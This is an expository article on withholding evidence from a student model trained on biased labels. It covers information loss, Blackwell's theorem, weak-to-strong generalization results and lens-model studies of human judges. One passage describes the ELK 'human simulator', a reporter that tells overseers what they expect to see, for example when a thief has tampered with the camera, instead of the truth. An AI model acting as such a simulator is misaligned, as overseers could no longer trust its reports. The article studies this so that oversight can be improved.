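# Withholding Evidence from a Student Model: Information Lost versus Supervisor Bias Removed

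## What is being withheld, from whom, and why?

Withholding evidence from a student model is a technique for training a machine-learning model on labels that are sometimes wrong. A person, a fixed rule or another model labels a large set of examples, and the student model learns from those labels. If the developer suspects that some evidence misleads the labeller, the developer can leave it out of the student's input. The student then cannot learn to rely on that evidence too much, but it also cannot learn anything true from it, so the technique can either raise or lower accuracy.

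Suppose a research institute wants a model that judges whether the main finding of a technical report is correct. It asks reviewers to mark each report in a large collection as correct or incorrect. The reviewers can see who wrote each report, and the author's reputation sways them. They pass some weak reports by well-known authors and fail some sound reports by unknown ones. The institute then trains its model on these marks, with the authors' names removed from the reports.

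However, well-known authors may be right more often, since reputations usually have some basis. If two reports read equally well and one is by a person who has already written twenty sound reports, a judge who cared only about the truth would think hers more likely to be right. Reviewers can therefore reasonably consider the name, but they give it more weight than the authors' records justify. When the institute deletes the name, it removes the justified weight along with the excess.

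The *supervisor* is the person or system that produces the labels. S is the supervisor's label, which here is 1 if the reviewers mark a report correct and 0 if they do not. Y is the truth on the same scale. The *student* is the model that learns from S. The *student's view*, X, is the part of each input that the student sees, here the text of the report. The *withheld evidence*, W, is what the supervisor used or could see but the student cannot, here the author's standing. A *restricted student* sees only X, and a *full-view student* sees both X and W. Unless otherwise stated, the restricted student lacks W both in training and in use.

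The reviewers see all the evidence and only the student's input changes, so the labels stay exactly as biased as they were. Journals with anonymous refereeing instead hide names from the referees, which changes the labels. Withholding evidence only from the student can be preferable when the labels already exist and would be too expensive to collect again, or when the supervisor needs the evidence to do the job. For example, a reviewer who cannot follow a long proof may have little to go on except who signed it.

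### Why a student copies the errors it can predict

Training adjusts the student so that its answers come closer to S. It doesn't use Y, since an institute that already had the truth for every report would not need reviewers. The institute wants to know whether a report is correct, but the student gets its lowest training error by predicting how the reviewers would mark it. These answers are the same when the reviewers are right, but when they are wrong in a way the student can predict, it lowers its training error by reproducing their mistake. A full-view student trained on thousands of marks will therefore raise its score for a report with a famous name on it, by about as much as the reviewers do.

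The AI alignment report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls a model that behaves this way a *human simulator*. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A person watches through a camera and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", and a component called the reporter is trained on those answers. One possible reporter truthfully translates the AI's internal information about the vault into plain language. Another, the simulator, predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. If a thief has tampered with the camera and the person answers "still there", the simulator matches the label and the truthful reporter does not. Any systematic mistake in the labels gives the simulator this advantage.

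Christiano and colleagues do think that a good enough training method could survive a few mistakes. If 10,000 examples suffice to teach honest answers, they reckon, then an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. Reviewers with a weakness for famous names will err far more often than that. (They also worry that training might produce the simulator even from flawless labels, because both reporters would then fit equally well. Withholding evidence is mainly a response to labels that do contain errors.)

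The restricted student does not see authors' names. Among training reports whose text shows about the same signs of quality, some are by well-known people and others by unknown ones, and the reviewers marked the well-known authors' reports more kindly. The student cannot tell the two groups apart, so it cannot raise its answer for well-known authors without raising it for everyone. Its best fit for all these reports is their average mark, in which undeserved passes offset undeserved failures. That average gets steadier with more examples.

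This averaging needs many examples, because a large model with a small training set can memorise individual marks, errors included. The errors also cancel fully only if overrating and underrating balance. If reviewers favour famous authors and treat everyone else fairly, the average is too high, and the student learns to be slightly lenient toward all reports. Deleting the author's name also does nothing about a bias based on something the student can see in the text, such as a preference for long reports.

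The supervisor's systematic error therefore has two parts. The *evidence-driven error* is the part that changes with W among inputs that look alike to the restricted student, and withholding W removes it. The *remaining bias* is the part that X alone predicts.

The student must also be unable to infer W from its remaining input. An author's favourite phrases or self-citations may reveal who she is, and the student can then recover much of what the institute deleted. The vault is a harder case. The footage plays the role of W because it is what fools the person, but the reporter draws on the AI's internal state and could work out from it what the camera will show. Deleting the video from the reporter's input would therefore withhold very little.

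### Systematic and random error

Errors that repeat are usually called systematic, and errors that average out are called random. The JCGM's international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement, defines systematic error as the component of measurement error that over repeated measurements "remains constant or varies in a predictable manner". The rest is random error. On this definition the effect of reputation is systematic even though it raises some marks and lowers others, because anyone who knows the author can predict the direction.

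The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Types of Measurement Error*, a guide for people who study diets through questionnaires, uses "systematic error" more narrowly, for measurements that depart from the true value in one consistent direction. Its warning that repeating a measurement does not reduce systematic error still applies here. Reviewers who are too kind to a famous author will still be too kind if they mark the same report ten times. A restricted student benefits instead from many reports that read alike but come from different authors.

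Whether an error is predictable depends on what the student can see. According to teaching material from Iowa State University, the boundary between systematic and random error depends largely on what we know. An error caused by reputation is systematic for the full-view student, which can see the name and learn the pattern, but the same error in the same marks is noise to the restricted student. Some errors, such as a tired reviewer's slip late in the day, are noise to both students, so withholding evidence makes no difference to these errors.

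### The best accuracy reachable from a given view

Even with perfect labels, a student that sees only part of the input will make mistakes, because reports that look the same to it can differ in whether they are correct. Suppose seven in ten of the reports that read a certain way are correct. The student has to give all of them the same answer. If it answers with some number g, and error means the squared gap between the answer and the truth, then its average error on the group is

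(spread of the truth around 0.7) + (g − 0.7)².

The student controls only the second term, which it can reduce to zero by answering 0.7, the group's average. The first term is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and no amount of training data lowers it. If the institute requires a yes or no, the student does best by always answering "correct", which is right for seven reports in ten.

A *conditional average*, written E[Y ∣ X], is the average of Y among cases with the same value of a feature X. Four such averages matter for the reviewing example.

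| | Among reports that read alike | Among reports that read alike, by authors of equal standing |
|---|---|---|
| Share that are correct | E[Y ∣ X], the best answer open to a restricted student | E[Y ∣ X, W], the best answer open to a full-view student |
| Share that reviewers mark correct | E[S ∣ X], what a restricted student learns from the labels | E[S ∣ X, W], what a full-view student learns from the labels |

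A student that knows the author can split reports that read alike into smaller groups. If well-known authors' reports are correct more often than unknown authors' reports, separate predictions for the two groups fit the truth better than a single prediction, so withholding the name raises the lowest error the student can achieve. This increase is the *information loss*. It is never negative, because a student that has the name can ignore it. It is zero if, among reports that read alike, the author's standing does not help predict which are correct.

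The information loss compares the best answers each student could give, but a student trained on the reviewers' marks does not give the best answers. The full-view student sees the author's name and, like the reviewers, gives it too much weight. The institute is therefore choosing between a student that misuses the name and one that never sees it. Which of them ends up closer to the truth depends on how badly the reviewers overrate fame and how much fame really indicates.

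Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, describe something similar for students limited by their internal representation, meaning the features that a model can combine into an answer. Such a student inherits the supervisor errors that it can represent and may filter out the others. It also has a "clean-label risk floor", the error that would remain if it learned from perfect labels. In their main case the student is mathematically a projection, which keeps the component of the labels that its features can express and drops the rest. Averaging over reports that read alike is also a projection. In both the truth and the supervisor's errors, it keeps whatever varies with X and removes whatever varies only with the author's standing.

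### Where the problem arises

Reviewers have long favored famous names, and this kind of bias has become a pressing problem in machine learning because people increasingly have to judge the work of systems that may be better at the task than they are. AI researchers call the problem of supervising such systems *scalable oversight*. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes it as supervising systems that could outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses code as its example. Models already write a great deal of code, and if they come to write millions of lines that nobody can follow, it may become very hard to tell whether they are doing what people intended.

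A person in that position will probably rely on something they can judge, such as the model's own summary of the program. The summary then has the same role as the author's name. It is evidence about whether the code works, but a persuasive summary can also lead the person to approve code that doesn't.

Nobody can score a method directly on such cases, because the supervisors cannot supply the correct answers. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed a laboratory version in which a small model stands in for the human supervisor and a large one for the more capable system. The experimenters train the small model on correct labels for a task, have it label new examples, and then train the large model on those weak labels. They also train another copy of the large model on correct labels to estimate its ceiling, meaning how well it can do with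 good supervision. *Weak-to-strong generalization* occurs when the large model, the student, becomes more accurate than its supervisor.

The standard score for these experiments is the *performance gap recovered*:

(student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor).

A student that reaches the ceiling scores 1. EleutherAI, a research group that has run the same kind of experiment on openly available models, points out that a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, scores 0. Burns and colleagues observe that plain training on unlimited weak labels should in theory produce such an imitator.

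In the standard design, both models read the same text, and the supervisor errs because it is less capable. Explanations of why the student might still outperform it usually focus on the student's capacity or training. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites earlier explanations based on the student's richer representation, heavier or different regularization (a penalty that discourages complicated fits), or stopping training before the student has absorbed the supervisor's errors. Withholding evidence instead changes the student's input, and the experimenter decides in advance which of the supervisor's errors the student cannot copy.

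That change complicates the score, since the ceiling also depends on the view. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the large model trained with correct labels reaches 90% on the full input but only 75% without W. A full-view student at 75% has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and its ceiling. A restricted student at 72% has recovered four fifths of its smaller gap but is less accurate. A comparison of students with different views therefore has to use the same ceiling for both, or use their accuracy on the correct labels.

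Burns and colleagues also list ways in which their experiments differ from the situation they stand for. Much of what their tasks require may already have appeared, at least indirectly, in the large models' pretraining text, so good answers may be easier to draw out than they would be for knowledge no person has written down. More important for withholding, future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, whereas nobody pretrains today's large models to predict the mistakes of small ones. Imitation of the supervisor may therefore look like a milder problem in these experiments than it will be with human supervisors, and a laboratory test could understate how much a student gains from not seeing what misled its supervisors.

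## How much does a student lose by not seeing the evidence?

The information loss is the difference in score between the best possible answers with and without the evidence, so it doesn't depend on the supervisor's errors. It does depend on how the institute scores answers. Hiding the same evidence can cause a large loss under one of the usual scoring rules (squared error, log loss and accuracy) and a small loss under another.

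### Three measures of the loss

Under squared error, the restricted student's lowest error for a group of reports that read alike is the variance of Y within the group. Part of that variance would remain even for a student that knew the author. The rest, which comes from the gap between well-known and unknown authors' shares of correct reports, is the loss:

information loss (squared error) = E[ Var( E[Y ∣ X, W] ∣ X ) ].

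The variance measures how much the share of correct reports differs across authors for a fixed text, and the outer average is over all texts.

Under log loss, the student gives a probability and pays the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever turned out to be true. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. An answer of 50% costs one bit either way, while an answer of 99% costs almost nothing if the report is correct and 6.6 bits if it is not. The lowest average cost open to the restricted student is the conditional entropy H(Y ∣ X), which is the uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. The loss from withholding W is

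I(Y; W ∣ X) = H(Y ∣ X) − H(Y ∣ X, W),

the *conditional mutual information*. It is the average amount by which learning W reduces uncertainty about the truth for someone who already has X.

When the measure is accuracy, the student gives each group its more common answer. If a share p of the group is correct, that answer is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger. The loss is the average of this probability for the student that sees the evidence minus the average for the student that does not.

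Suppose that 60% of the reports that read a certain way are correct. Well-known authors wrote half of them and got 65% right, and unknown authors wrote the other half and got 55% right. A student that can't see the author's name should predict 60% for every report, which is 0.05 off for each group, so its squared error is higher by 0.05² = 0.0025 on average. Hiding the name also raises the average entropy from 0.963 to 0.971 bits, a loss of about 0.008 bits. Accuracy stays at 60%, because the best answer to every one of these reports is "correct" with or without the name.

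Now let W be stronger evidence, such as whether a second laboratory got the same result. In another group, half of the reports are correct, including 80% of those where the second laboratory agreed and 20% of those where it did not. Hiding W from the student raises squared error by 0.09, loses about 0.28 bits of information, and lowers accuracy by 30 points. The table adds three more cases, and W splits the group in half in each.

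| Share correct in the group | Share correct in each half | Loss in squared error | Loss in bits | Loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% and 55% | 0.0025 | 0.008 | none |
| 50% | 80% and 20% | 0.09 | 0.28 | 30 points |
| 80% | 95% and 65% | 0.0225 | 0.11 | none |
| 50% | 55% and 45% | 0.0025 | 0.007 | 5 points |
| 1% | 2% and 0% | 0.0001 | 0.010 | none |

Hiding the evidence behind the 95/65 split increases squared error nine times as much as hiding the evidence behind the 55/45 split. However, hiding the 95/65 evidence does not lower accuracy, whereas hiding the 55/45 evidence lowers it by five percentage points.

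The loss depends on how the lowest average error a student can reach curves as a function of p, the probability that a report is correct. Under squared error this is p(1 − p), an arch with the same curvature everywhere, so only the distance between the halves matters. Entropy also forms an arch, but it bends more sharply near 0 and 1, so withholding the evidence loses more bits for the split between 2% and 0% than for the 65/55 split, even though it adds only one twenty-fifth as much squared error. Under accuracy the lowest error is the smaller of p and 1 − p, which forms two straight lines that meet in a peak at one half. Evidence therefore has no value for accuracy unless it moves some reports across one half and so reverses the answer.

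### A perfect learner never gains by seeing less

All three curves bend downward or run straight, and so does the curve for any other scoring rule. For any fixed answer, the average penalty is a straight-line function of p. The student picks the best answer at each p, so its curve follows the lowest of these lines at each p and never bends upward. Splitting a group and averaging the errors of its parts therefore never gives a higher error than that of the whole group.

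The statistician David Blackwell generalized this observation into a theorem about sources of information in the early 1950s. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states it as three equivalent conditions on two sources, A and B. The first is that B is a *garbling* of A, meaning that a random process that doesn't depend further on the truth can turn A into B. The second is that every strategy available to someone with B is also available to someone with A. The third is that every Bayesian decision-maker, with any prior beliefs and any loss function, does at least as well with A as with B. Deleting the author's name is a simple garbling, so a perfect learner does at least as well with the full view as without the name.

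That direction of the theorem is easy. According to *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020), it follows from Jensen's inequality, the general form of the argument about curves. The converse is harder and more informative here. If one source is not a garbling of another, some decision goes strictly worse without the first source. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) proves this by constructing such a decision. So hiding W is harmless for every purpose only if W adds nothing about the truth to what X already indicates. Otherwise, the loss will appear under some scoring rule, even if accuracy doesn't change.

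In the 65/55 split, names don't improve accuracy, but they can still be useful. Suppose the institute gains 2 units when it relies on a correct report and loses 3 when it relies on an incorrect one. Without names, relying on a report from the 60% group is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 on average. With names, the institute can rely only on the well-known authors' reports, which are worth 0.65 × 2 − 0.35 × 3 = 0.25 each on average.

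*Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) points out that Blackwell's ordering is only partial. It ranks a view above any garbled version of itself, but it may not rank seeing the author's name against seeing the author's institution. A developer choosing which of the two to hide has to decide what the answers will be used for and pick a measure that suits that use.

The theorem also assumes a decision-maker who knows the true probabilities, so it guarantees nothing for a student trained on the reviewers' marks. Withholding evidence can help such a student.

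### A bound when the evidence adds little

A developer may have reason to think that W adds only a little to X, without knowing how that little will affect a particular scoring rule. Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-View Learning*, supply a bound for this case. They study learning from two views of the same thing, such as pictures from two camera angles, or a document and its translation. They assume that someone who has either view would learn little more about the truth from the other. Withholding needs only one half of that assumption, that I(Y; W ∣ X) is small. Then, for any loss that runs between 0 and 1,

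(best loss from X alone) − (best loss from X and W) ≤ √I(Y; W ∣ X).

The proof starts from a restricted student that guesses the missing evidence. It takes a report, draws an author at random from those whose reports read the same way, and answers as the ideal full-view student would for that author. The drawn author has no connection with this particular report, so the guesser's answers fit the truth less well than the full-view student's. The gap depends on how far the probabilities given the text and the author are from the probabilities given the text alone. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in loss to the square root of the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. Averaged over all reports, that divergence is exactly I(Y; W ∣ X). The best restricted student does at least as well as this guesser, so the bound applies to it too.

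For the 80/20 split, the information is 0.193 nats (natural-log units; one bit is 0.693 nats), and the bound allows a loss of up to 44 points of accuracy. The true loss is 30 points. Keeping the constants in Pinsker's inequality tightens the bound to √(I/2), or 31 points. For the 65/55 split, the original bound allows a loss of up to 7 points, and the true loss is zero.

The square root makes the guarantee weak when I(Y; W ∣ X) is small, which is when a developer would most like to use it. The original bound guarantees a loss of at most one point of accuracy only if I(Y; W ∣ X) is at most 0.0001 nats, about a fiftieth of the information in the 65/55 split. Squared error has a tighter bound. When the true answer is yes or no, Pinsker's inequality limits the loss to I/2, with no square root. For the 65/55 split, this limit is 0.0026, and the true loss is 0.0025.

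The restricted student can predict poorly even when I(Y; W ∣ X) is small, as Sridharan and Kakade note about their own assumption. For example, if the text and the author's name together carry almost no information about Y, hiding the name loses almost nothing.

*Multi-view Intact Space Learning* (Xu, Tao and Xu, 2019) restates the bound for any number of views, with the square root taken over the information in all the unseen views given the seen ones. The student may lose little if the institute hides only the author's name or only the institution, because each indicates much of the same thing. Hiding both can cause a far larger loss than the two small losses added together, so the institute has to work out the loss for the whole set of evidence it means to hide.

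### With little data, hiding a useless feature can still hurt

A real student has a limited training set, and usually many different solutions fit it. Adding or removing a feature can change which one the student learns, even if the feature carries no information of its own. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, isolate this effect in a setting where withholding a feature loses no information. The labels are correct, and each is an exact weighted sum of features that the student always sees. The withheld feature is another weighted sum of those same features, so anyone who knew the weights could compute it. However, the student has fewer training examples than features, so many sets of weights fit the examples perfectly. It picks the set with the smallest sum of squares, as gradient descent does in linear regression.

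Their smallest example has two visible features, z₁ and z₂. The true relationship is Y = 2z₁ + 2z₂, and the withheld feature is W = z₁ + αz₂ for some number α. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so W = 1 and Y = 2. The restricted student fits it with a weight of 2 on z₁ and leaves the weight on z₂ at 0, because z₂ is 0 in the training example. The full-view student could use the same weights, but it finds a smaller solution with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on W, so the squared weights sum to 2 instead of 4. Because W contains αz₂, this student in effect predicts 2z₁ + αz₂, which gives z₂ a weight of α that the training data doesn't support.

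If α is 2, that opinion is right and the full-view student makes no errors. If α is −1, the full-view student is off by 3 for each unit of z₂, whereas the restricted student is off by 2. The full-view student does better whenever α is between 0 and 4.

With more features, seeing W can help a student on some inputs and hurt it on others. Suppose Y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and W = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the one training example again shows only z₁. The full-view student learns the right coefficient for z₂ but is off by 4 on z₃, while the restricted student is off by 2 on both. So whether hiding W helps depends on which features vary among the student's later inputs. Khani and Liang prove that knowing how W relates to the truth is not enough to settle the question. Even if W and Y are statistically independent in both the training and the test data, either student can be more accurate.

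They then trained models on three more realistic tasks, repeating each experiment 50 times. The first task was to name the left digit in a pair of handwritten digits. Withholding the label of the right digit, which matched the left 90% of the time, lowered average accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. The second was to tell whether a celebrity in a photograph wore lipstick, and withholding a label for earrings lowered accuracy from 83.5% to 82.5%. The third was to predict whether human raters had marked an online comment as toxic. Replacing 17 identity terms, such as "gay" and "black", with a neutral marker lowered accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%.

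Accuracy changed much more in some groups than these averages suggest. Among celebrities with earrings but no lipstick, it rose from 33.3% to 59.1%, while among those with both it fell from 95.0% to 84.1%. When the two digits differed, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 64.1%. Removing one feature could also make the student rely more on another. Removing hair colour but keeping the earrings label lowered accuracy on the earrings-only photographs from 37.0% to 33.3%.

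The choice among solutions does not explain all of these drops. It fits the digit pairs best, because the student without the right-hand label still saw the picture of that digit, and the gap between the two students shrank as Khani and Liang added training examples. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy by training further on the full-view model's guesses for unlabelled examples. With the comments, removing the terms destroys real information, because some comments are toxic about one group and harmless about another. Khani and Liang also found bias in the raters' marks, for example a comment marked toxic because it called a user gay. The test marks came from the same raters, so some of the lost 1.1 points may be lost agreement with their prejudice. Accuracy against the supervisor's labels cannot separate that loss from a loss of accuracy on the truth.

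A developer who sees accuracy fall after hiding some evidence should repeat the comparison with more training data. The extra data should shrink the part of the drop that depends on which solution the student learns, but it will not shrink the part caused by the missing information.

### What human judges know beyond the listed cues

Psychologists have long measured something close to the information loss in people. Egon Brunswik's *lens model* treats a person's judgment and the outcome being judged as functions of the same cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) gives an example from an older study in which pathologists judged the severity of Hodgkin's disease from biopsy slides. The cues were coded characteristics of the slides, and the researcher compared the pathologists' judgments with how many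 months the patients lived.

The analyst fits two linear models to the cues, one predicting the judgments (S, in the notation for students and supervisors) and one predicting the outcomes (Y). Each leaves something unexplained. If a pathologist noticed a feature of the slide that nobody had coded, and it bore on survival, the two unexplained parts would tend to rise and fall together. Their correlation is called C, and it enters the *lens model equation*:

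r = G · Rₑ · Rₛ + C · √(1 − Rₑ²) · √(1 − Rₛ²).

Here r is the correlation between judgments and outcomes, Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcome, and Rₛ measures how well they predict the judgments. G is the correlation between the predicted outcomes and the predicted judgments. A positive C indicates that the judge had valid information beyond the listed cues or used those cues in a valid non-linear way. The equation cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

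*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) Judgments correlated 0.55 with outcomes on average. The mean of C was only 0.05 and its median was zero. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a similarly small average, 0.08, from earlier research, and therefore leave C out of their own analysis.

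These averages probably understate what judges know in ordinary work. Many of the tasks were laboratory exercises in which the experimenter generated the outcome from the cues, so judges could know nothing relevant beyond the cues. Karelaia and Hogarth also set C to zero where a paper gave no value for it. C averaged 0.17 in the 27 tasks with expert judges, against 0.03 for novices. It averaged 0.13 where the judges had to find or infer the cues themselves and 0.03 where the experimenter supplied them. Karelaia and Hogarth take the second difference to mean that judges were relying on information the investigators had not modelled.

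C can also be converted to the squared-error scale: a linear student given the judge's judgment as well as the cues would explain a further C²(1 − Rₑ²) of the variance in the outcome. With the experts' averages, C = 0.17 and Rₑ = 0.74, this is about 1.3%. The figure is rough because it combines averages from different tasks. It also probably underestimates the value of the evidence itself, because a judge who misuses good evidence will have a smaller C than the evidence would support.

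The same data include a simple restricted student, a linear model of a judge's own judgments that learns from the judge's labels and sees only the cues. Psychologists call replacing the judge with this model *bootstrapping*. In Karelaia and Hogarth's data, the model's predictions correlated 0.64 with outcomes on average, against 0.55 for the judges, because the model applies the judge's policy without the judge's inconsistency. They caution that a proper test would use fresh cases. The model's advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts, and it shrank across tasks as C rose.

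## Which supervisor errors disappear, and which remain?

Like the linear models of human judges, a restricted student drops its supervisor's inconsistency. It also loses every supervisor habit that depends on evidence withheld from the student, and keeps the others, some of which are mistakes.

### Splitting the reviewers' error

Take again a group of reports that read alike, half by well-known authors, who got 65% right, and half by unknown authors, who got 55% right. Suppose the reviewers pass 90% of the well-known authors' reports and 40% of the unknown authors'. Single marks also contain slips, but the averages show the systematic error. For a given text and author it is

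b(X, W) = E[S ∣ X, W] − E[Y ∣ X, W],

which comes to +25 points for well-known authors and −15 for unknown ones.

The restricted student learns the average mark, 65%, although 60% of the reports are correct. The 5 points between them are the remaining bias:

remaining bias = E[b ∣ X] = E[S ∣ X] − E[Y ∣ X].

Subtracting the remaining bias from b leaves the evidence-driven error, which pushes the marks of look-alike reports in opposite directions depending on the author.

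| | Well-known authors | Unknown authors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that reviewers mark correct | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Share that are correct | 65% | 55% | 60% |
| Reviewers' systematic error | +25 | −15 | +5 |
| Remaining bias | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Evidence-driven error | +20 | −20 | 0 |

The reviewers' systematic squared error is 0.0425, of which 0.04 is evidence-driven error and 0.0025 is remaining bias. The two parts add up exactly because the evidence-driven error averages to zero among look-alike reports. Deleting the name therefore removes about 94% of the systematic squared error in this group.

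For the same reviewers with the same prejudice, the size of the remaining bias also depends on the share of reports written by well-known authors. If they had written three in eight, favouritism and harshness would have cancelled exactly, and the restricted student's average would have been fair. If they had written four in five, its average would have been inflated by 17 points.

Errors also need many marks to cancel. To the restricted student, the marks in this group look like tosses of a coin that lands on "correct" 65% of the time. The average of 100 such marks is typically off by about 5 percentage points, which is as much as the remaining bias. With 10,000 marks it is off by about half a point, but the remaining bias is unchanged. These counts are only a rough guide, because real reports rarely read alike and a student has to pool similar ones.

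### Equal accuracy, different errors

In small experiments in 2023, Burns and colleagues held the supervisor's error rate fixed and changed which examples it got wrong. They withheld nothing from the student, but the experiments are directly relevant to which errors disappear and which remain.

For one set they ran science questions through a mid-sized model from the GPT-4 family and kept its internal activations, a long list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a linear classifier that saw only the first part of each list. It learned from 10,000 correctly labelled questions and then labelled 13,000 others. The student was a linear classifier that saw the whole list, so it could in principle reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student did little better than the supervisor and agreed with it noticeably more often than the supervisor was right.

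They then replaced these labels with correct ones, flipping some at random until the accuracy was the same as before. The student was substantially more accurate than these labels. Finally, they took a supervisor that used 300 of the features and randomly flipped some of its answers. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that this supervisor had before the flips. This case is the closest to the reviewers' marks. The student averaged out the added noise, as a restricted student does with evidence-driven error, but kept the supervisor's own mistakes, as it does with remaining bias.

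Random flips make reviewer errors look slightly less harmful than they are. They pull every average toward one half (flip a fifth of the marks in a group where 60% are correct, and the average drops to 56%), but they never move it past one half. This is why noise unrelated to the input leaves the best classifier unchanged even at substantial rates, a 2013 result by Natarajan and colleagues that *SIMIT* (2026) cites. Reviewers whose errors lean one way can move the average past one half. If a remaining bias raises the average by 5 points, it does not affect accuracy in a group where 60% of the reports are correct, but it reverses the answer where 48% are correct.

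Burns and colleagues also compared six sets of labels on ordinary language tasks, all with a small model's error rate. One set was the small model's own answers. The other five were the true labels, flipped on random examples, on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples a strong model was least sure about, or on those it most confidently got right. How well the student generalized varied greatly between the sets. Students often kept improving throughout training when the flips were random. When they trained on the small model's answers, they often improved for a while and then began to learn its mistakes, and this happened much faster with errors on the longest prompts. In the reviewing example, a preference for long reports would be this kind of remaining bias.

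In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the supervisor trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to every prompt that gave its verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", and asked what the student thought. The student recovered about 0.2 of the performance gap on the original tasks and 0.002 with the added sentence. When training included a *confidence loss*, an extra term that rewards confident answers even where they contradict the label, the student recovered about 0.8 of the gap on the original tasks. It recovered 0.046 with the added sentence, and results differed widely between tasks.

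Here W is the added sentence. Deleting it recovers the original tasks and restores the whole gain from weak-to-strong training. No sensible developer would paste the verdict into the input, but an institute does nearly the same thing if it leaves the reviewers' comments attached to each report.

Experiments outside this setting also found that random errors did less harm than consistent ones. Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021), in *Label noise in segmentation networks*, trained networks to outline brain tumours on scans after distorting the outlines in the training data. Random warping lowered the score by at most 4 to 6%, even when the warps were unrealistically large. Shifting every outline by the same 5 pixels lowered it by about 10%, and a 30-pixel shift lowered it by about half for three of the four networks. The comparison understates the harm from random error, though, because the program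 drew a new warp each time a scan came up in training. The network therefore saw many versions of each outline, whereas a report is marked only once. When Vorontsov and Kadoury shuffled some outlines between scans and kept the shuffle fixed, the network did worse than if they had left those scans out.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fixed the wrong labels in advance, which is closer to the institute's position. Their model picks one of several named options for a message, such as the department that should handle a ticket, and they trained it on 2,818 examples. Giving a fifth of the examples a random wrong option lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, so even random errors did some harm with so few examples. When the wrong option was instead the one the model already tended to confuse with the right one, accuracy fell by 7.4 points. Each figure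 comes from a single run, and Khan and Misri used the test items to choose the confusable options, which may exaggerate the gap.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a contrary result for pretrained models that read many labelled examples in their prompt. Labels that a model had generated worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with random mistakes. The paper's explanation is that the generated labels agreed better with the model's own understanding of the task. A prompt leaves little room for averaging, and these labels didn't come from a separate supervisor, so the result is weak evidence about students with large training sets. Still, an institute with few marks may not be able to average out the noise that hiding the name creates.

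### Which part of the error reaches the student

Much of the theory from 2025 and 2026 concerns how a student's features filter its supervisor's mistakes. Li and Cai show that the supervisor's accuracy alone doesn't determine the student's. They construct two situations in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the errors are spread in the same way, yet the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The situations differ only in whether the supervisor's large error lies in a direction that the student's features can express. An institute that picks the more accurate of two review panels may therefore end up with the worse student if that panel's mistakes depend on the text and the other's depend on the names.

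Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze how a linear student learns. Under stochastic gradient descent, the student first learns the directions along which the inputs vary most. It inherits the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned, but only a small fraction of the error in the others.

Wu and colleagues also consider what the supervisor leaves out. Suppose the reviewers never open the data appendix. Their marks don't depend on it, so the student learns to ignore it too, even though it sees the appendix. Wu and colleagues prove that a student with such a supervisor stays worse than one trained on the truth, even with unlimited labels. In the terms used here, this is remaining bias, because anyone who reads the faulty appendix can predict that the mark will be too high. Their guarantee that a student will beat its weak supervisor assumes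 that the supervisor has no such blind spots.

*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows a similar asymmetry. Its supervisor and student both use ridge regression, which fits a linear model while penalising large weights. If the supervisor's penalty is too weak, it fits some of the noise in its training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out part of that noise. If the supervisor's penalty is at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty never does better. An excessive penalty makes the supervisor's predictions systematically too close to zero, and the student's penalty can only shrink them further. A student with a different kind of penalty that suits the task better can still outperform the supervisor, but that improvement comes from the better penalty and not from filtering out the supervisor's errors.

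A student can avoid its supervisor's errors only by disagreeing with it. In *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that the student's error can differ from the supervisor's by at most a constant times the square root of their disagreement. This bound limits how much worse the student can be as well as how much better, so disagreement makes improvement possible but doesn't guarantee it. A student that closely imitates its supervisor also ends up about as over- or underconfident.

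Some results go further and use disagreement to measure the improvement. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises this line of work in the inequality

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (disagreement − ε),

where ε is a slack term, and criticises the common assumption that the student is able to express the truth. A restricted student usually can't, because the truth depends partly on W. In the reviewing example, the student's 65% is 25 points away from the reviewers' average for either kind of author, a squared disagreement of 0.0625. The reviewers' error is only 0.0425. Without the slack, the inequality would promise a negative squared error. Of those 25 points, 20 are evidence-driven error and 5 are the real difference between the authors' records, which the student also missed. A developer who measures how far a restricted student departs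 from its labels is counting both.

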